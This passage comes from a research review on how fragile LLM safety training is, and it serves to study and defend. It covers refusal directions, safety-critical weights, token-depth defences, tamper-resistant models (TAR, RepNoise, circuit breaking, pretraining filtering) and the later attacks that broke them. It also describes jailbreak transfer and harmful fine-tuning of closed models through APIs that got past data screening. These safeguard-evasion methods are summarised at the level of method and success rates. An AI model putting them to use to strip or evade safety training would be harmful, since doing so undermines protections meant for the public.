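However, Joad and colleagues found that strengthening any one of these directions had almost the same effect. The model refused more harmful and harmless requests together, and the choice of direction mainly affected how it phrased the refusal. With the safety direction removed, the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were vague or beyond its abilities. The 2024 finding that a simple change can switch off safety refusals was right, but it doesn't fully describe how models refuse.

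Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 that models represent the harmfulness of a request and the decision to refuse it in separate directions, according to *Minionese* (2026), which reviews this research. A trick prompt can suppress the refusal while the signal of harm remains. In the experiments on audio models, training on harmless data also suppressed refusal but preserved the detection of harm. These findings and the result from *Any-Depth Alignment* suggest that a model that has lost its refusals often still contains information a defence could use.

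### A small share of the weights

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024), Wei, Huang and colleagues searched the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions of Llama 2-Chat for weights that mattered for refusing harmful requests but not for ordinary tasks. These made up about 3% of the total. The team also broke each table of weights into simpler components, called ranks, and found that about 2.5% of the ranks were critical to safety but not to ordinary tasks.

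With the critical weights disabled, the 7-billion-weight model went from refusing every harmful request to refusing fewer than 10%. Its average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% originally. Some of the altered versions would fail the condition that a tampered model must keep 90% of its abilities. But one version, altered by rank, kept its accuracy at 58% and refused only 29% of plain harmful requests. The measure of refusal was crude because it counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success for the attacker, even if it was useless.

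Wei and colleagues found that safety and ability depend on some of the same weights. When they disabled the weights most important to safety without excluding those needed for ordinary tasks, accuracy fell to about 35%.

Safety does not seem to depend entirely on a small set of weights, because protecting such a set during further training did not preserve it. The researchers froze almost half of the model's weights, choosing those most important to safety, and then trained the rest on 50 everyday examples from Alpaca. The model failed to refuse 91% of harmful requests, the same share as with nothing frozen. The researchers suggested that training can create new routes around the original safety mechanism.

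In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) found that the main directions in which safety fine-tuning had changed the weights of five Llama and Qwen models were not specific to safety. Training on harmful answers had more effect along these directions than along others, but so did training on mathematics. In another test, the researchers trained models on a mixture of one part harmful answers to four parts mathematics, then removed the changes along the same directions. This made the models both less harmful and worse at mathematics.

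These results are in tension, but both can be true. Wei and colleagues showed that damaging a small part of the model can disable refusals, and Ponkshe and colleagues showed that this part is not a separate safety module that can be isolated. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) still lists sparse weights, along with early tokens, among the explanations for lost safety.

### Safe and unsafe requests in an invented language

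A published chat model has been through several kinds of training, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of safety fine-tuning. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, avoided this problem by building a small artificial language. Each request combined an operation with something to perform it on, and only certain combinations counted as unsafe, just as "design a cycle" is harmless but "design a bomb" is not. They taught small models to follow instructions in this language, then applied three methods of safety fine-tuning and compared the models before and after.

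Safety fine-tuning made the activations for safe and unsafe requests form separate clusters. For each request x, the researchers measured

τ(x) = distance from x to the average unsafe request − distance from x to the average safe request

so that τ is positive for a request that looks safe inside the model and negative for one that looks unsafe. The gap between the two groups widened with stronger safety training. The change in the weights responsible for this was small and specialised. It had a large effect on unsafe requests and almost none on safe ones.

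This helped explain why trick prompts work. The researchers built artificial versions of several known tricks, and the most effective one succeeded 97.2% of the time against one of the safety-tuned models. The activations for successful trick prompts resembled those for safe requests, so the specialised change hardly affected them.

The result might have been an artifact of the invented language, so Jain and colleagues looked for the same clusters in Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and their chat versions, using 500 safe and unsafe instructions in English. The clusters appeared there too, especially in the deeper layers. This test was possible because Meta had published both versions of each model. It isolated the effect of safety training less cleanly than the test on artificial models did, because the base models had no instruction training either. If Meta had also published a checkpoint from after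 instruction training but before safety training, the comparison would have been as precise as the one with artificial models.

### Better training methods

The token-depth result has led most directly to improvements. Qi, Panda and colleagues reasoned that if refusals are fragile because models are never trained to stop partway through a harmful answer, developers should train them to do so. They made 256 examples in which an answer starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal, and mixed these with harmless instructions to preserve the model's other behaviour. The researchers could not retrain Llama 2 from the beginning because Meta had not published its training process, so they trained the finished chat model further on this mixture. The table shows how often four attacks succeeded on their set of harmful requests.

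| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Original model | After deeper training |
|---|---|---|
| Answer started with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Answer started with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Computer-generated text added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied settings for sampling answers | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The retraining made the model's answers only slightly worse. In a standard comparison, judges preferred the retrained model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, against 51.8% for the original model. The retrained model kept more of its safety than the original when the researchers trained it further on harmless data, but training on harmful data could still break its safety training.

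Their second method penalises large shifts in the probabilities of an answer's first five tokens during later fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%, but with the penalty it rose only to 4.6%. After fine-tuning on a harmless task, summarising conversations, the rate was 3.2% with the penalty and 23.4% without it, and the summaries were almost as good. The penalty reduced performance more on school mathematics, where accuracy was 37.4% instead of 41.7%.

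Anyone who has downloaded a model can leave the penalty out, so the method suits companies that control the training, such as those that sell a fine-tuning API. Experiments on open weights therefore produced a defence that is mainly useful for closed models, which is one of the clearer examples of the benefit that advocates of release have in mind. The defence is incomplete even for closed models. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) notes that later work got past defences that act only on the first tokens of an answer.

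Researchers have also used token depth to judge new training methods. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged training method with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which is commonly used to train models on pairs of better and worse answers. Averaged over three models, the staged method suppressed harmful text 2.7 times as strongly as DPO did between positions 20 and 100 of an answer. It also made the models more resistant to harmful openings.

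Refusal directions have had more mixed results as a defence. Han and Takahashi used a direction taken from an original chat model to strengthen refusals in its published derivatives, without retraining. This patch raised the average safety score of the Llama group by 8.5 points, putting it above the original model. But it also had a side effect consistent with Joad and colleagues' finding that refusals of harmful and harmless requests move together. In the Qwen group, one version of the patch improved the score for refusing help with cyberattacks by 26.8 points and worsened the score for needless refusals by 21.8. Han and Takahashi tested the patch only on fixed sets of prompts, not against attackers who adapt to it.

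The other findings have mostly ruled methods out. Freezing the safety-critical weights failed, and so did filtering harmful changes out of an update. Jain and colleagues had modest success with exaggerating the weight change from safety fine-tuning, which made models trained with the weakest of their three safety fine-tuning methods more resistant to trick prompts without hurting performance on safe requests. Researchers have since built models intended to survive deliberate tampering.

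### Whether developers already knew

A sceptic could object, with some justification, that this research only describes a weakness developers already knew about. Neural networks tend to lose what they learned earlier when they learn something new, and researchers had described this "catastrophic forgetting" long before Llama 2. Qi, Zeng and colleagues offered it as a possible explanation for their results. Developers should not have been surprised that later fine-tuning could remove a thin layer of refusals added near the end of training.

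But a developer could not have worked out what to change from that general knowledge. The token-depth research identified a specific cause, predicted that training models to stop partway through a response would help, and confirmed it. No one could have worked out in advance that freezing half of the weights would fail, which is useful to know before building a product on the idea.

It is harder to establish what developers knew privately. OpenAI was already screening customers' fine-tuning data when Qi, Zeng and colleagues submitted 100 plainly harmful examples, but its screening flagged none of them. The researchers told OpenAI before publishing and expected that it might add protections. OpenAI may have known of the weakness and accepted it, or underestimated it. Either way, private knowledge does not help other developers, or customers who fine-tune a model for a school and assume its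 safety training will last.

A stronger form of the objection is that developers could have done this research themselves. They have the base model, the chat model, every checkpoint in between and access to the training process, which Qi, Panda and colleagues lacked. Three of the researchers on the token-depth paper worked at Google DeepMind, and one of the two models the team studied was Google's. Public weights let the other researchers, who were at Princeton, take part and publish, and let anyone else check the result on the same models.

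Published base models are enough for studying some questions about mechanism, because researchers can safety-tune them themselves, but this cannot show how well a developer's own safety training holds up. Jain and colleagues got their cleanest results from models they had trained themselves. Ponkshe and colleagues safety-tuned base models with a public dataset and reached the same conclusions as with the developers' versions. Other researchers wanted models that developers had already safety-tuned. Wei and colleagues chose Llama 2-Chat for its public weights and its "extensive safety tuning process", and complained that too few strongly safety-tuned models were public for them to test others. Qi, Panda and colleagues chose Llama 2 and Gemma because they considered the safety training in these models the closest available to that of leading closed ones.

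The evidence for premise 3 is therefore good, but it comes from only a few releases. When Joad and colleagues revised the single-direction finding in 2026, they used Gemma, Llama and Qwen models from 2023 and 2024. Under NTIA's marginal standard, this evidence gives much less support for releasing another chat model of the same kind.

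## Publishing hardened models for others to break

Most of the models in this research had ordinary safety training, which was not designed to survive tampering. From 2024, several academic teams took open chat models, usually Meta's, added training meant to make them resist tampering, and published the hardened models with claims about how much tampering they could withstand. Other researchers downloaded some of these models and attacked them. These attacks are the most direct test so far of the argument for release, because each case involves a specific claim about robustness and a public model on which anyone can check it.

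### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced the best-known hardening method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. TAR exposes a model to simulated attacks during training. They used it mainly to remove dangerous knowledge, so that a model could not help with biological, chemical or cyber weapons even after an attacker retrained it. They measured this knowledge with WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that cover expert background knowledge, not actual instructions for weapons. Guessing gives a score of 25%.

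The team started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta chat model with 8 billion weights. A first round of training pushed the model's activations for dangerous text towards random values, which lowered its WMDP score. This initial safeguard did not have to resist tampering. TAR proper came next, and repeated these steps 750 times:

1. Copy the model and attack the copy by fine-tuning it for 64 steps. This is the inner loop.
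2. Check how confidently the attacked copy predicts dangerous text.
3. Adjust the original model so that the same attack would leave the copy less confident, while keeping its behaviour on harmless text as it was. This is one step of the outer loop.

In symbols, the training tries to

minimise λ₁ × E[T(attack(θ))] + λ₂ × R(θ)

θ stands for the model's weights, attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack, and E for the average over simulated attacks. T is low when the attacked model is very uncertain about what comes next in a dangerous text. R is low when the model still predicts harmless text well and its activations on that text stay close to their starting values. The two λs set the balance between resistance and usefulness. For biosecurity, the team counted resistance four times as heavily as usefulness.

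Strictly, the third step requires calculating how a small change to the original weights would carry through all 64 steps of the attack. This may not be feasible, so TAR instead works out which change would help at the attacked weights and applies it to the original weights.

The choice of T made a large difference. Earlier work had tried to maximise the attacker's prediction error. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the error rose sharply for the first few steps of the attack and then fell again, so an attacker could succeed by continuing the attack. When they rewarded uncertainty instead, the defence eventually held against the simulated attacker at every step.

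Tamirisa and colleagues attacked the finished TAR model with 26 kinds of fine-tuning, most of them 500 steps long. Its biosecurity score after an attack averaged 35.2%, compared with 70.5% for the original Llama model and 64.9% for a model treated with an earlier method for removing knowledge. TAR did less to preserve refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, the TAR model complied with 63.9% of harmful requests on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary chat model.

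The team reported that TAR reduced accuracy on general knowledge by 10.6 percentage points on average, and that the biosecurity version lost nearly a fifth of its original accuracy. They also found TAR less reliable against attacks that train a small add-on instead of all the model's weights, a weakness that an average over 26 attacks can hide.

### Disrupting the activations for harmful text

Circuit breaking, also called representation rerouting, trains a model without simulating attacks. It first records the model's activations for harmful and harmless examples. It then trains small add-on weights at several layers to keep the activations for harmless examples the same and to make those for harmful examples perpendicular to the originals. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes the purpose as scrambling the model's processing of harmful text.

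The inventors of circuit breaking presented it in 2024 mainly as a defence against hostile prompts, and did not promise that it would survive a particular number of training steps. Early evidence on its resistance to tampering was mixed. One benchmark ranked it as the most tamper-resistant method for suppressing knowledge. But in Tamirisa and colleagues' test of refusals, the circuit-breaker model complied with 84.8% of harmful requests after fine-tuning, a higher rate than the ordinary chat model's.

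Representation noising (RepNoise), which Domenic Rosati and colleagues published in 2024, works on a similar principle. It trains the model so that its activations for harmful questions and answers look like random noise at every layer, with the aim of leaving an attacker no harmful information to recover. Rosati's team reported that a RepNoise version of Llama-2-7B-Chat still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, but that fine-tuning with a high enough learning rate could break the defence.

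### Leaving dangerous material out of pretraining

The methods above all start from a model that has already learned the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues instead tried to keep the model from learning it. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text, and varied whether and how strictly they filtered biological-threat material out of the training data.

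The filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for terms on a blocklist and flagged those with two or more, about 8.4% of the pretraining documents. The strictest version of the filter discarded all the flagged documents, including many harmless ones. A weaker version used a small language model in the last phase of training to check the flagged documents and restore those that looked safe. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

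O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scored 46% on WMDP's biology questions. They therefore kept only 868 questions that three other models had failed to guess from the answer options alone. They also prepared 1,076 questions in a format where the model never sees the options side by side.

For the main attack, the researchers fine-tuned each model on 305 million tokens of scientific text related to biological threats. This took 10,000 steps and about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors. They concluded that the filtered models resisted this training, and that filtering outperformed methods applied after pretraining by more than a factor of ten. They saw no loss of unrelated abilities. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text also left the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats unchanged, whereas the same training quickly undid circuit breaking.

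Filtered models still did well when the researchers put a paper's abstract containing the answer before the question. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. The team also trained models on deliberately false biology documents, which often increased their scores on the test.

These models had no instruction training or safety fine-tuning, so they are base models in the sense used here. They are protected by their lack of knowledge, and the experiment did not test whether a developer can make refusals last.

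### Running the same attack five times

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) downloaded the published RepNoise and TAR models and tested them under conditions close to those of the original papers. The original RepNoise code presented the training examples in the same order each time, so an attack always gave the same result. Qi, Wei and colleagues kept the model, code, data, settings and harmfulness judge, but shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times.

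They reproduced the published RepNoise result with shuffling off, and with shuffling on, that result lay within the range of the five runs. But at two of the training speeds that Rosati's team had tested, the most harmful of the five runs was about as harmful as an undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat after an attack. An attacker could therefore break the model by repeating an attack that the original paper had counted as a failure.

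The same thing happened with TAR. The original paper reported that two attacks failed completely and that a third raised the biosecurity score to about 45%. Qi, Wei and colleagues ran each 1,000-step attack five times, and the best run of each exceeded 60%, close to the original Llama model's score. Small changes to the training schedule made the attacks succeed more consistently, as did replacing the TAR team's training program with a widely used public one.

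Some of the original attacks had failed because their first few training steps changed the weights so much that they damaged the model, and the attacks never recovered. Attacks with a steadier start removed most of the protection. This is a problem for TAR because its designers chose T specifically to avoid a defence that works only at the beginning of an attack.

The first published TAR model had also kept much of the knowledge it was supposed to lose. It scored about 25% on the standard biosecurity test, the same as guessing. When Qi, Wei and colleagues put the same questions in Llama's usual chat format and read the answers in full, the model scored above 45% without any tampering. The TAR team independently found that biology text had contaminated the data meant to preserve harmless abilities, and released a second model trained without that text.

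The second version no longer revealed its knowledge when the format changed, but it often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense. It had also lost abilities that the original tests did not cover. It scored 4.8% on school mathematics, compared with 74.4% for the untreated Llama model, and 21.1% on a programming test, compared with 54.7%. Before any attack, it complied with 18.8% of a set of general harmful requests, compared with 4.3% for the untreated model. Training it to forget one kind of dangerous knowledge seems to have made it less likely to refuse harmful requests in general.

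### A wider search for attacks

Qi, Wei and colleagues tested only two defences and deliberately stayed close to the attacks in the original papers. Hossain and colleagues searched more widely with TamperBench, testing 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, including training on harmless data. They made 40 attempts to find the most damaging settings for each pair of model and attack, and counted only results that met the 90% condition on abilities.

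The 21 models included five hardened versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which the researchers used exactly as published. These were made with TAR, circuit breaking, CRL (which extends circuit breaking), and two methods that train a model while interfering with its activations. An automatic judge rated each answer from 0 to 1 according to whether it complied and how specific and convincing it was.

Every model had a worst-case score above 0.74. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 0.88 without a defence, and CRL was barely better at 0.87. TAR lowered the worst case by 0.12, the clearest gain among the hardened models, but it scored only about 0.18 on a test of knowledge and reasoning before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Most of that loss came from wrong answers, and part came from failing to follow the answer format. Since the harmfulness score is higher for specific and convincing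 answers, some of TAR's apparent safety may be a loss of ability. The 90% condition does not correct for this, because it covers only the damage an attacker does.

Most of these attacks retrained the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, asked whether an attacker needs to train a hardened model. They used two methods that take little compute and exploit findings from mechanistic research that refusal depends heavily on one direction in the activations and on the first words of an answer. They tested these methods on TAR and on SEAM, a defence designed to make a model lose its general abilities when somebody trains it on harmful data. Across three sets of harmful requests, success rates rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

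TAR held up better than SEAM. On one set of requests to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the stronger of the two attacks succeeded 85% of the time against the undefended model, 73% against SEAM and 26% against TAR. So TAR gave substantial protection against a kind of attack that its training had not included. These rates favour the attacker, because a request counted as a success if any of 96 variants of the attack worked on it. When Kuo and colleagues chose one variant in advance, using separate requests, the rates were 58% for SEAM and 6% for TAR.

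The paper's figures for TAR are not entirely consistent. On another set of requests, it reports success rates of both 33% and 77% for what it describes as the same full search. The evidence against SEAM is stronger because SEAM failed badly on all three sets of requests. Kuo and colleagues also proposed adding one of their attacks to the hardening process, which cut success rates by 10% to 20%.

### Why the published model matters

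Kuo and colleagues trained the TAR and SEAM models themselves, so others can question how well they reproduced the methods. Their TAR training simulated attacks of 4 to 16 steps, whereas the original TAR training used 64. On one set of harmful requests, their TAR model complied 29% of the time before any attack, compared with 7% for the model it was trained from. A supporter of TAR could reasonably object that a properly trained version would have done better.

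That objection is harder to dismiss for TAR because the method is difficult to use. O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their comparison partly because they considered it compute-intensive and delicate. When someone else's version of such a method fails, the method may be weak or the training may have gone wrong.

Qi, Wei and colleagues attacked the designers' own checkpoints, the same weights that the original papers had described, and reproduced the original results before changing anything. When the results then changed, the cause had to be in the attack or the test. If the designers had published only their code, the cause would have been less certain, because anyone who retrained the model would have obtained different weights.

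However, a broken checkpoint does not prove that a method can never work. The second TAR model fixed a fault in the first, and a third might have been better still. Judging the method itself requires testing several models trained with it, and TamperBench provides some of this evidence. Hossain and colleagues also implemented seven defences, including TAR, and applied each to three models. TAR reduced average harmfulness under malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. Two of the other defences destroyed most of the Llama models' abilities, and the attacks still restored most of the harmfulness. None of the seven withstood the full range of attacks while keeping the model useful.

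TAR is a particularly clear case of outside tests correcting an error (premise 3). According to Qi, Wei and colleagues, the TAR paper originally claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps, based on tests with 28 attackers. The revised version claims "hundreds of steps" and reports 26 attackers. It cites the re-evaluation and thanks several of the people who carried it out for useful discussions. The false impression of robustness lasted only a few months, at least among people who read both papers.

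Publishing the hardened models was also an unusually easy decision. They were research prototypes built on Llama models that anyone could already download without the extra defences, so releasing them gave attackers almost nothing new. This reasoning does not apply to a company releasing the first public copy of a more capable model, even if outsiders would learn just as much from breaking its defences.

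### Thousands of steps or hundreds

Casper and colleagues write that papers on defences often report resistance to "thousands or tens of thousands of examples" of adversarial fine-tuning. As far as they know, however, outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred steps at most.

The comparison mixes two units, examples and training steps. A training step usually processes a batch of examples, so a 300-step attack with batches of 64 processes 19,200 examples. A defence that resists 10,000 examples and one that fails after 200 steps could therefore be equally strong. TamperBench repeats the observation with both figures in steps, which makes the gap look larger than the original wording supports. For TAR, the gap is real in either unit, because its first claim was for 5,000 steps and the attacks that broke it took 1,000 steps.

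Rosati, Zeng and colleagues compare models more consistently in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*. They fine-tuned each model for up to 510 steps at several training speeds and recorded when it passed 60% on the WMDP biology questions. The table gives the result at the speed that worked best for the attacker, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Score before attack | Steps to pass 60% |
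|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no defence | 48.2% | 10 |
| Circuit breaking | 25.1% | 23 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | 30 |
| TAR | 29.0% | 66 |
| Deep Ignorance, strict filter | 40.8% | 126 |

The results depended heavily on training speed. At the slowest speed, TAR was still at 30.7% after 510 steps, and RepNoise was at 46.8%. A designer who tested only that speed could truthfully report that a model resisted hundreds of steps, even though an attacker who tried a few other speeds could break it in fewer than a hundred. According to the paper, all the defended models except the filtered one used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so these TAR and RepNoise models are not the ones that Qi, Wei and colleagues downloaded.

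Data filtering is a partial exception. In the worst case, the filtered model lasted 126 steps, about twice as long as TAR but far short of 10,000. At a slower speed, it reached only 47.6% after 510 steps. Differences between the two tests could account for some of the gap. O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that models could guess, whereas Rosati, Zeng and colleagues report scores on all of WMDP's biology questions, where picking the longest answer earns 46%. Some of the recovery may therefore have been better guessing. Still, only the designers' own tests support the claim of resistance to 10,000 steps.

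In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues question why filtering works. They could do their experiment only because O'Brien and colleagues had published both the filtered and unfiltered Deep Ignorance models. They rewrote some of the unfiltered model's weights in a mathematically equivalent form, which required no training and left its outputs unchanged. In their test, this model then took longer to recover the dangerous knowledge than the filtered one. The missing information therefore may not fully explain the original difference in recovery time between the two models. The researchers limit this conclusion to their own runs and training budget.

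Filtering also works against only some dangers. According to Casper and colleagues, it works best when a developer removes a whole field of science or engineering. It does not create lasting safeguards against toxic language, make refusals last, or remove narrower scientific topics. One implementation had no effect on gpt-oss. Casper and O'Brien led both this review and the Deep Ignorance work, so they have no obvious reason to understate what filtering can do.

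The newest results suggest that pretraining is still the most promising stage to intervene. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, out of the pretraining data and also periodically trained the model to predict such text badly. To bring a model with 1 billion weights up to the level of an unfiltered one, an attacker then needed more than 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone. The published results cover only small models, and the figure comes from the method's designers, as the early figures for TAR did.

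### How the defenders replied

Tamirisa and colleagues still defend their method in their revised paper. They acknowledge that TAR depends on which attacks it trains against, argue that designers can patch particular weaknesses as they find them, and present their results as evidence that progress is possible. But patching a model does not fix copies that people have already downloaded.

Rosati had led the work on RepNoise. In the 2026 paper on convergence rates, he and his colleagues found that all ten earlier defences they tested failed once they varied the training speed. They now think slowing down training can help prevent accidental tampering but gives only limited security against a determined attacker.

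Some evidence supports this more modest use. In TamperBench, CRL reduced average harmfulness from 0.35 to 0.26 after training on harmless data, although it did almost nothing against malicious attacks. Hossain and colleagues also tried a weakened attack with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data. Booster, a defence they tuned against this attack, cut the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength version of the attack, no configuration of the two defences they tuned kept the score below 0.82.

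Qi, Wei and colleagues suggested that designers limit their claims about a model's robustness, as security ratings for safes do. One such rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A similar claim for a model would specify the attacker's methods and budget, and testers would search thoroughly for successful attacks within those limits.

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues also have a mathematical reason to doubt that slowing down training can ever stop a capable attacker. In an idealised setting, the best standard training methods are guaranteed to reach their goal after a number of steps given by

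√(2LD² / ε) − 1

D is the distance between the model's current weights and the attacker's goal, and ε is how close to the lowest possible error the attacker needs to get. L measures curvature, which is how abruptly the slope of the error changes as the weights move. High curvature forces an attacker to take small steps. A defender can do little about D, because fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a short way, so the practical option is to raise L. The number of steps grows with the square root of L, so multiplying the steps by 100 requires multiplying L by 10,000.

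SpecDef, the team's own defence, rewrites a few layers of the model to raise the curvature sharply without changing the outputs. This took less than 15 seconds for a version of gpt-oss with 20 billion weights. With SpecDef at high enough settings, ordinary fine-tuning ruined the model instead of making it harmful, and the defence hardly changed the model's abilities before the attack.

An attacker can undo SpecDef by making the model larger. SpecDef raises M, the largest factor by which any of the model's weight matrices can stretch its input. The team proved that an attacker with a model about k times as large can reduce M to its k-th root. If the defender has raised M to 1,000,000, a model three times as large brings it down to 100. If the defender squares M, the attacker only has to double k to reach the same level. Raising M therefore forces the attacker to use a larger model, but the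 required size grows much more slowly than M.

The researchers conclude that future defences will need to do something other than slow down training. Filtering may be an alternative, because an attacker has to supply the missing knowledge as well as the computing power. Casper and colleagues caution that nobody yet knows how hard it would be for attackers to find suitable training text.

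## Whether the findings apply to closed and newer models

Nearly all the models in these experiments had published weights, and many had only 7 or 8 billion parameters. The most capable models are closed, and the argument for release depends on the findings applying to them too (premise 4). A specific attack sometimes carries over from an open model to a closed one, but more often the two share only the general weakness.

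### Hostile prompts from open models

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used an automated search to find text strings that, when added to a harmful request, made open models comply. The search required the models' weights, but anyone could then paste the strings into a closed chatbot. The table shows how often closed models complied with 388 harmful requests.

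| Closed model | Plain request | With the strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 66.0% |

The last column counts a request as a success if any of four strings worked, which favors the attacker. The researchers also suspected that the rate for GPT-3.5 was misleadingly high. They had run the search on two open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, and Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's answers, so it was partly a copy of the model under attack. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) supports this suspicion. It compared 20 open models and found that the more alike two models' activations were, the more jailbreaks (prompts that get past safety training) they shared, though some dissimilar pairs also shared strong jailbreaks.

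Vicuna and Guanaco are awkward examples for anyone who wants companies to publish safety-tuned models. Outside researchers made both by fine-tuning Meta's first Llama, a base model, so the best-known transfer of attacks from open to closed models did not depend on a developer publishing its own safety training.

Strings of this type now transfer poorly between model families. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested strings that had worked on Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model, on seven other models. They worked roughly 22% to 36% of the time on other Qwen models, up to 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and less than 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These rates are not directly comparable with those from 2023, because the test concerned hostile instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads. Other kinds of prompt transfer better. *Less Diverse, Less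 Safe* (2025) reports that prompts developed on open models still worked on several closed ones.

How well a closed model resists hostile prompts now depends heavily on which company made it. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, tested four leading models and estimated the cost to an attacker of finding a universal jailbreak, one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biology. The estimate was $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026) and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (*AI Security Leaderboard*, the 2026 technical report). FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000. These figures assume an attacker with little skill. For some models, expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by ten.

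The UK government's AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, but the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Xander Davies, a researcher at the institute, attributes such gains to engineering effort rather than greater intelligence. In Davies (2025), *State of Jailbreaks*, a model's general capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in its resistance to jailbreaks. Researchers therefore cannot extrapolate from a small open model to a larger one by adjusting for the difference in capability.

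### Fine-tuning closed models

Hostile prompts don't change a model's weights, so outsiders have had to use fine-tuning APIs to learn whether closed models also lose their safety training when someone changes the weights.

FAR.AI did this in February 2025. In *Illusory Safety*, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro, then the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google allowed customers to fine-tune. They also fine-tuned an open model, a Llama with 70 billion weights that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. The team tried only hostile prompts on the full R1, which has 671 billion weights, although people often describe the study as a test of that model.

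They scored the models with StrongREJECT, a test that gives zero for a refusal or a useless answer and 100% for specific, convincing help. Before fine-tuning, the models refused almost everything, and the highest harmfulness score was 6%, for Gemini. Afterwards, all four scored above 80% and seldom refused. One version of the attack on the DeepSeek model scored over 93%, but the researchers read the answers and found that the model had stopped reasoning and its answers had become much worse. They reported a different version, after reading its answers too.

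The study shows that an open model and three closed ones, from four companies with different safety methods, had the same basic weakness. It does not rank the four models. The attacks on GPT-4o and Claude used 100 harmful examples each, while the one on Gemini used 5,000.

Later that year, four of these researchers and three others published a fuller study, *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025). They wrote that earlier research on open-weight models and older closed ones could "tell us little" about current closed models, because companies had begun to moderate their fine-tuning APIs. OpenAI's screening had missed 100 plainly harmful examples in 2023, but by 2025 an attacker could no longer count on such examples getting through.

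The attacks got past the screening of customers' training data by OpenAI and by Amazon, which offered fine-tuning for Claude 3 Haiku. Google's service did not screen the data. The most effective type of attack reached nearly the maximum harmfulness score on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A fine-tuning job on a closed model cost $50 on average and took between an hour and a half and four hours. Attacking GPT-4.1, then the newest OpenAI model open to fine-tuning, took ten minutes of engineering and less than an hour in total. Of the four OpenAI models tested for general knowledge, three did about as well as before the attack, and GPT-4.1 mini did worse. The scoring method, StrongREJECT, does not check whether a harmful answer is correct, so the study does not show how useful the answers would be to a criminal.

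Research on open models had therefore suggested the right answer, but it could not have established it, because downloaded models have no moderation system and so could not show how well OpenAI's worked. Open models still helped the team work out what made the attacks stronger. The team varied the training settings on two models with 8 billion weights, where a run took about 15 minutes.

Outsiders are losing the ability to check closed models by fine-tuning them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025), in November 2025 Google let customers fine-tune its flagship Gemini 2.5 Pro, but OpenAI offered GPT-4.1 and not GPT-5, and Anthropic offered only Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024. OpenAI has since closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers and will stop existing customers from starting new jobs on January 6, 2027. GPT-4o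 and GPT-4.1 will shut down on January 14, after which nobody outside the company will be able to repeat the 2025 experiments on them. Google still sells fine-tuning, and Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* uses the recent Gemini 3.5 Flash as its example.

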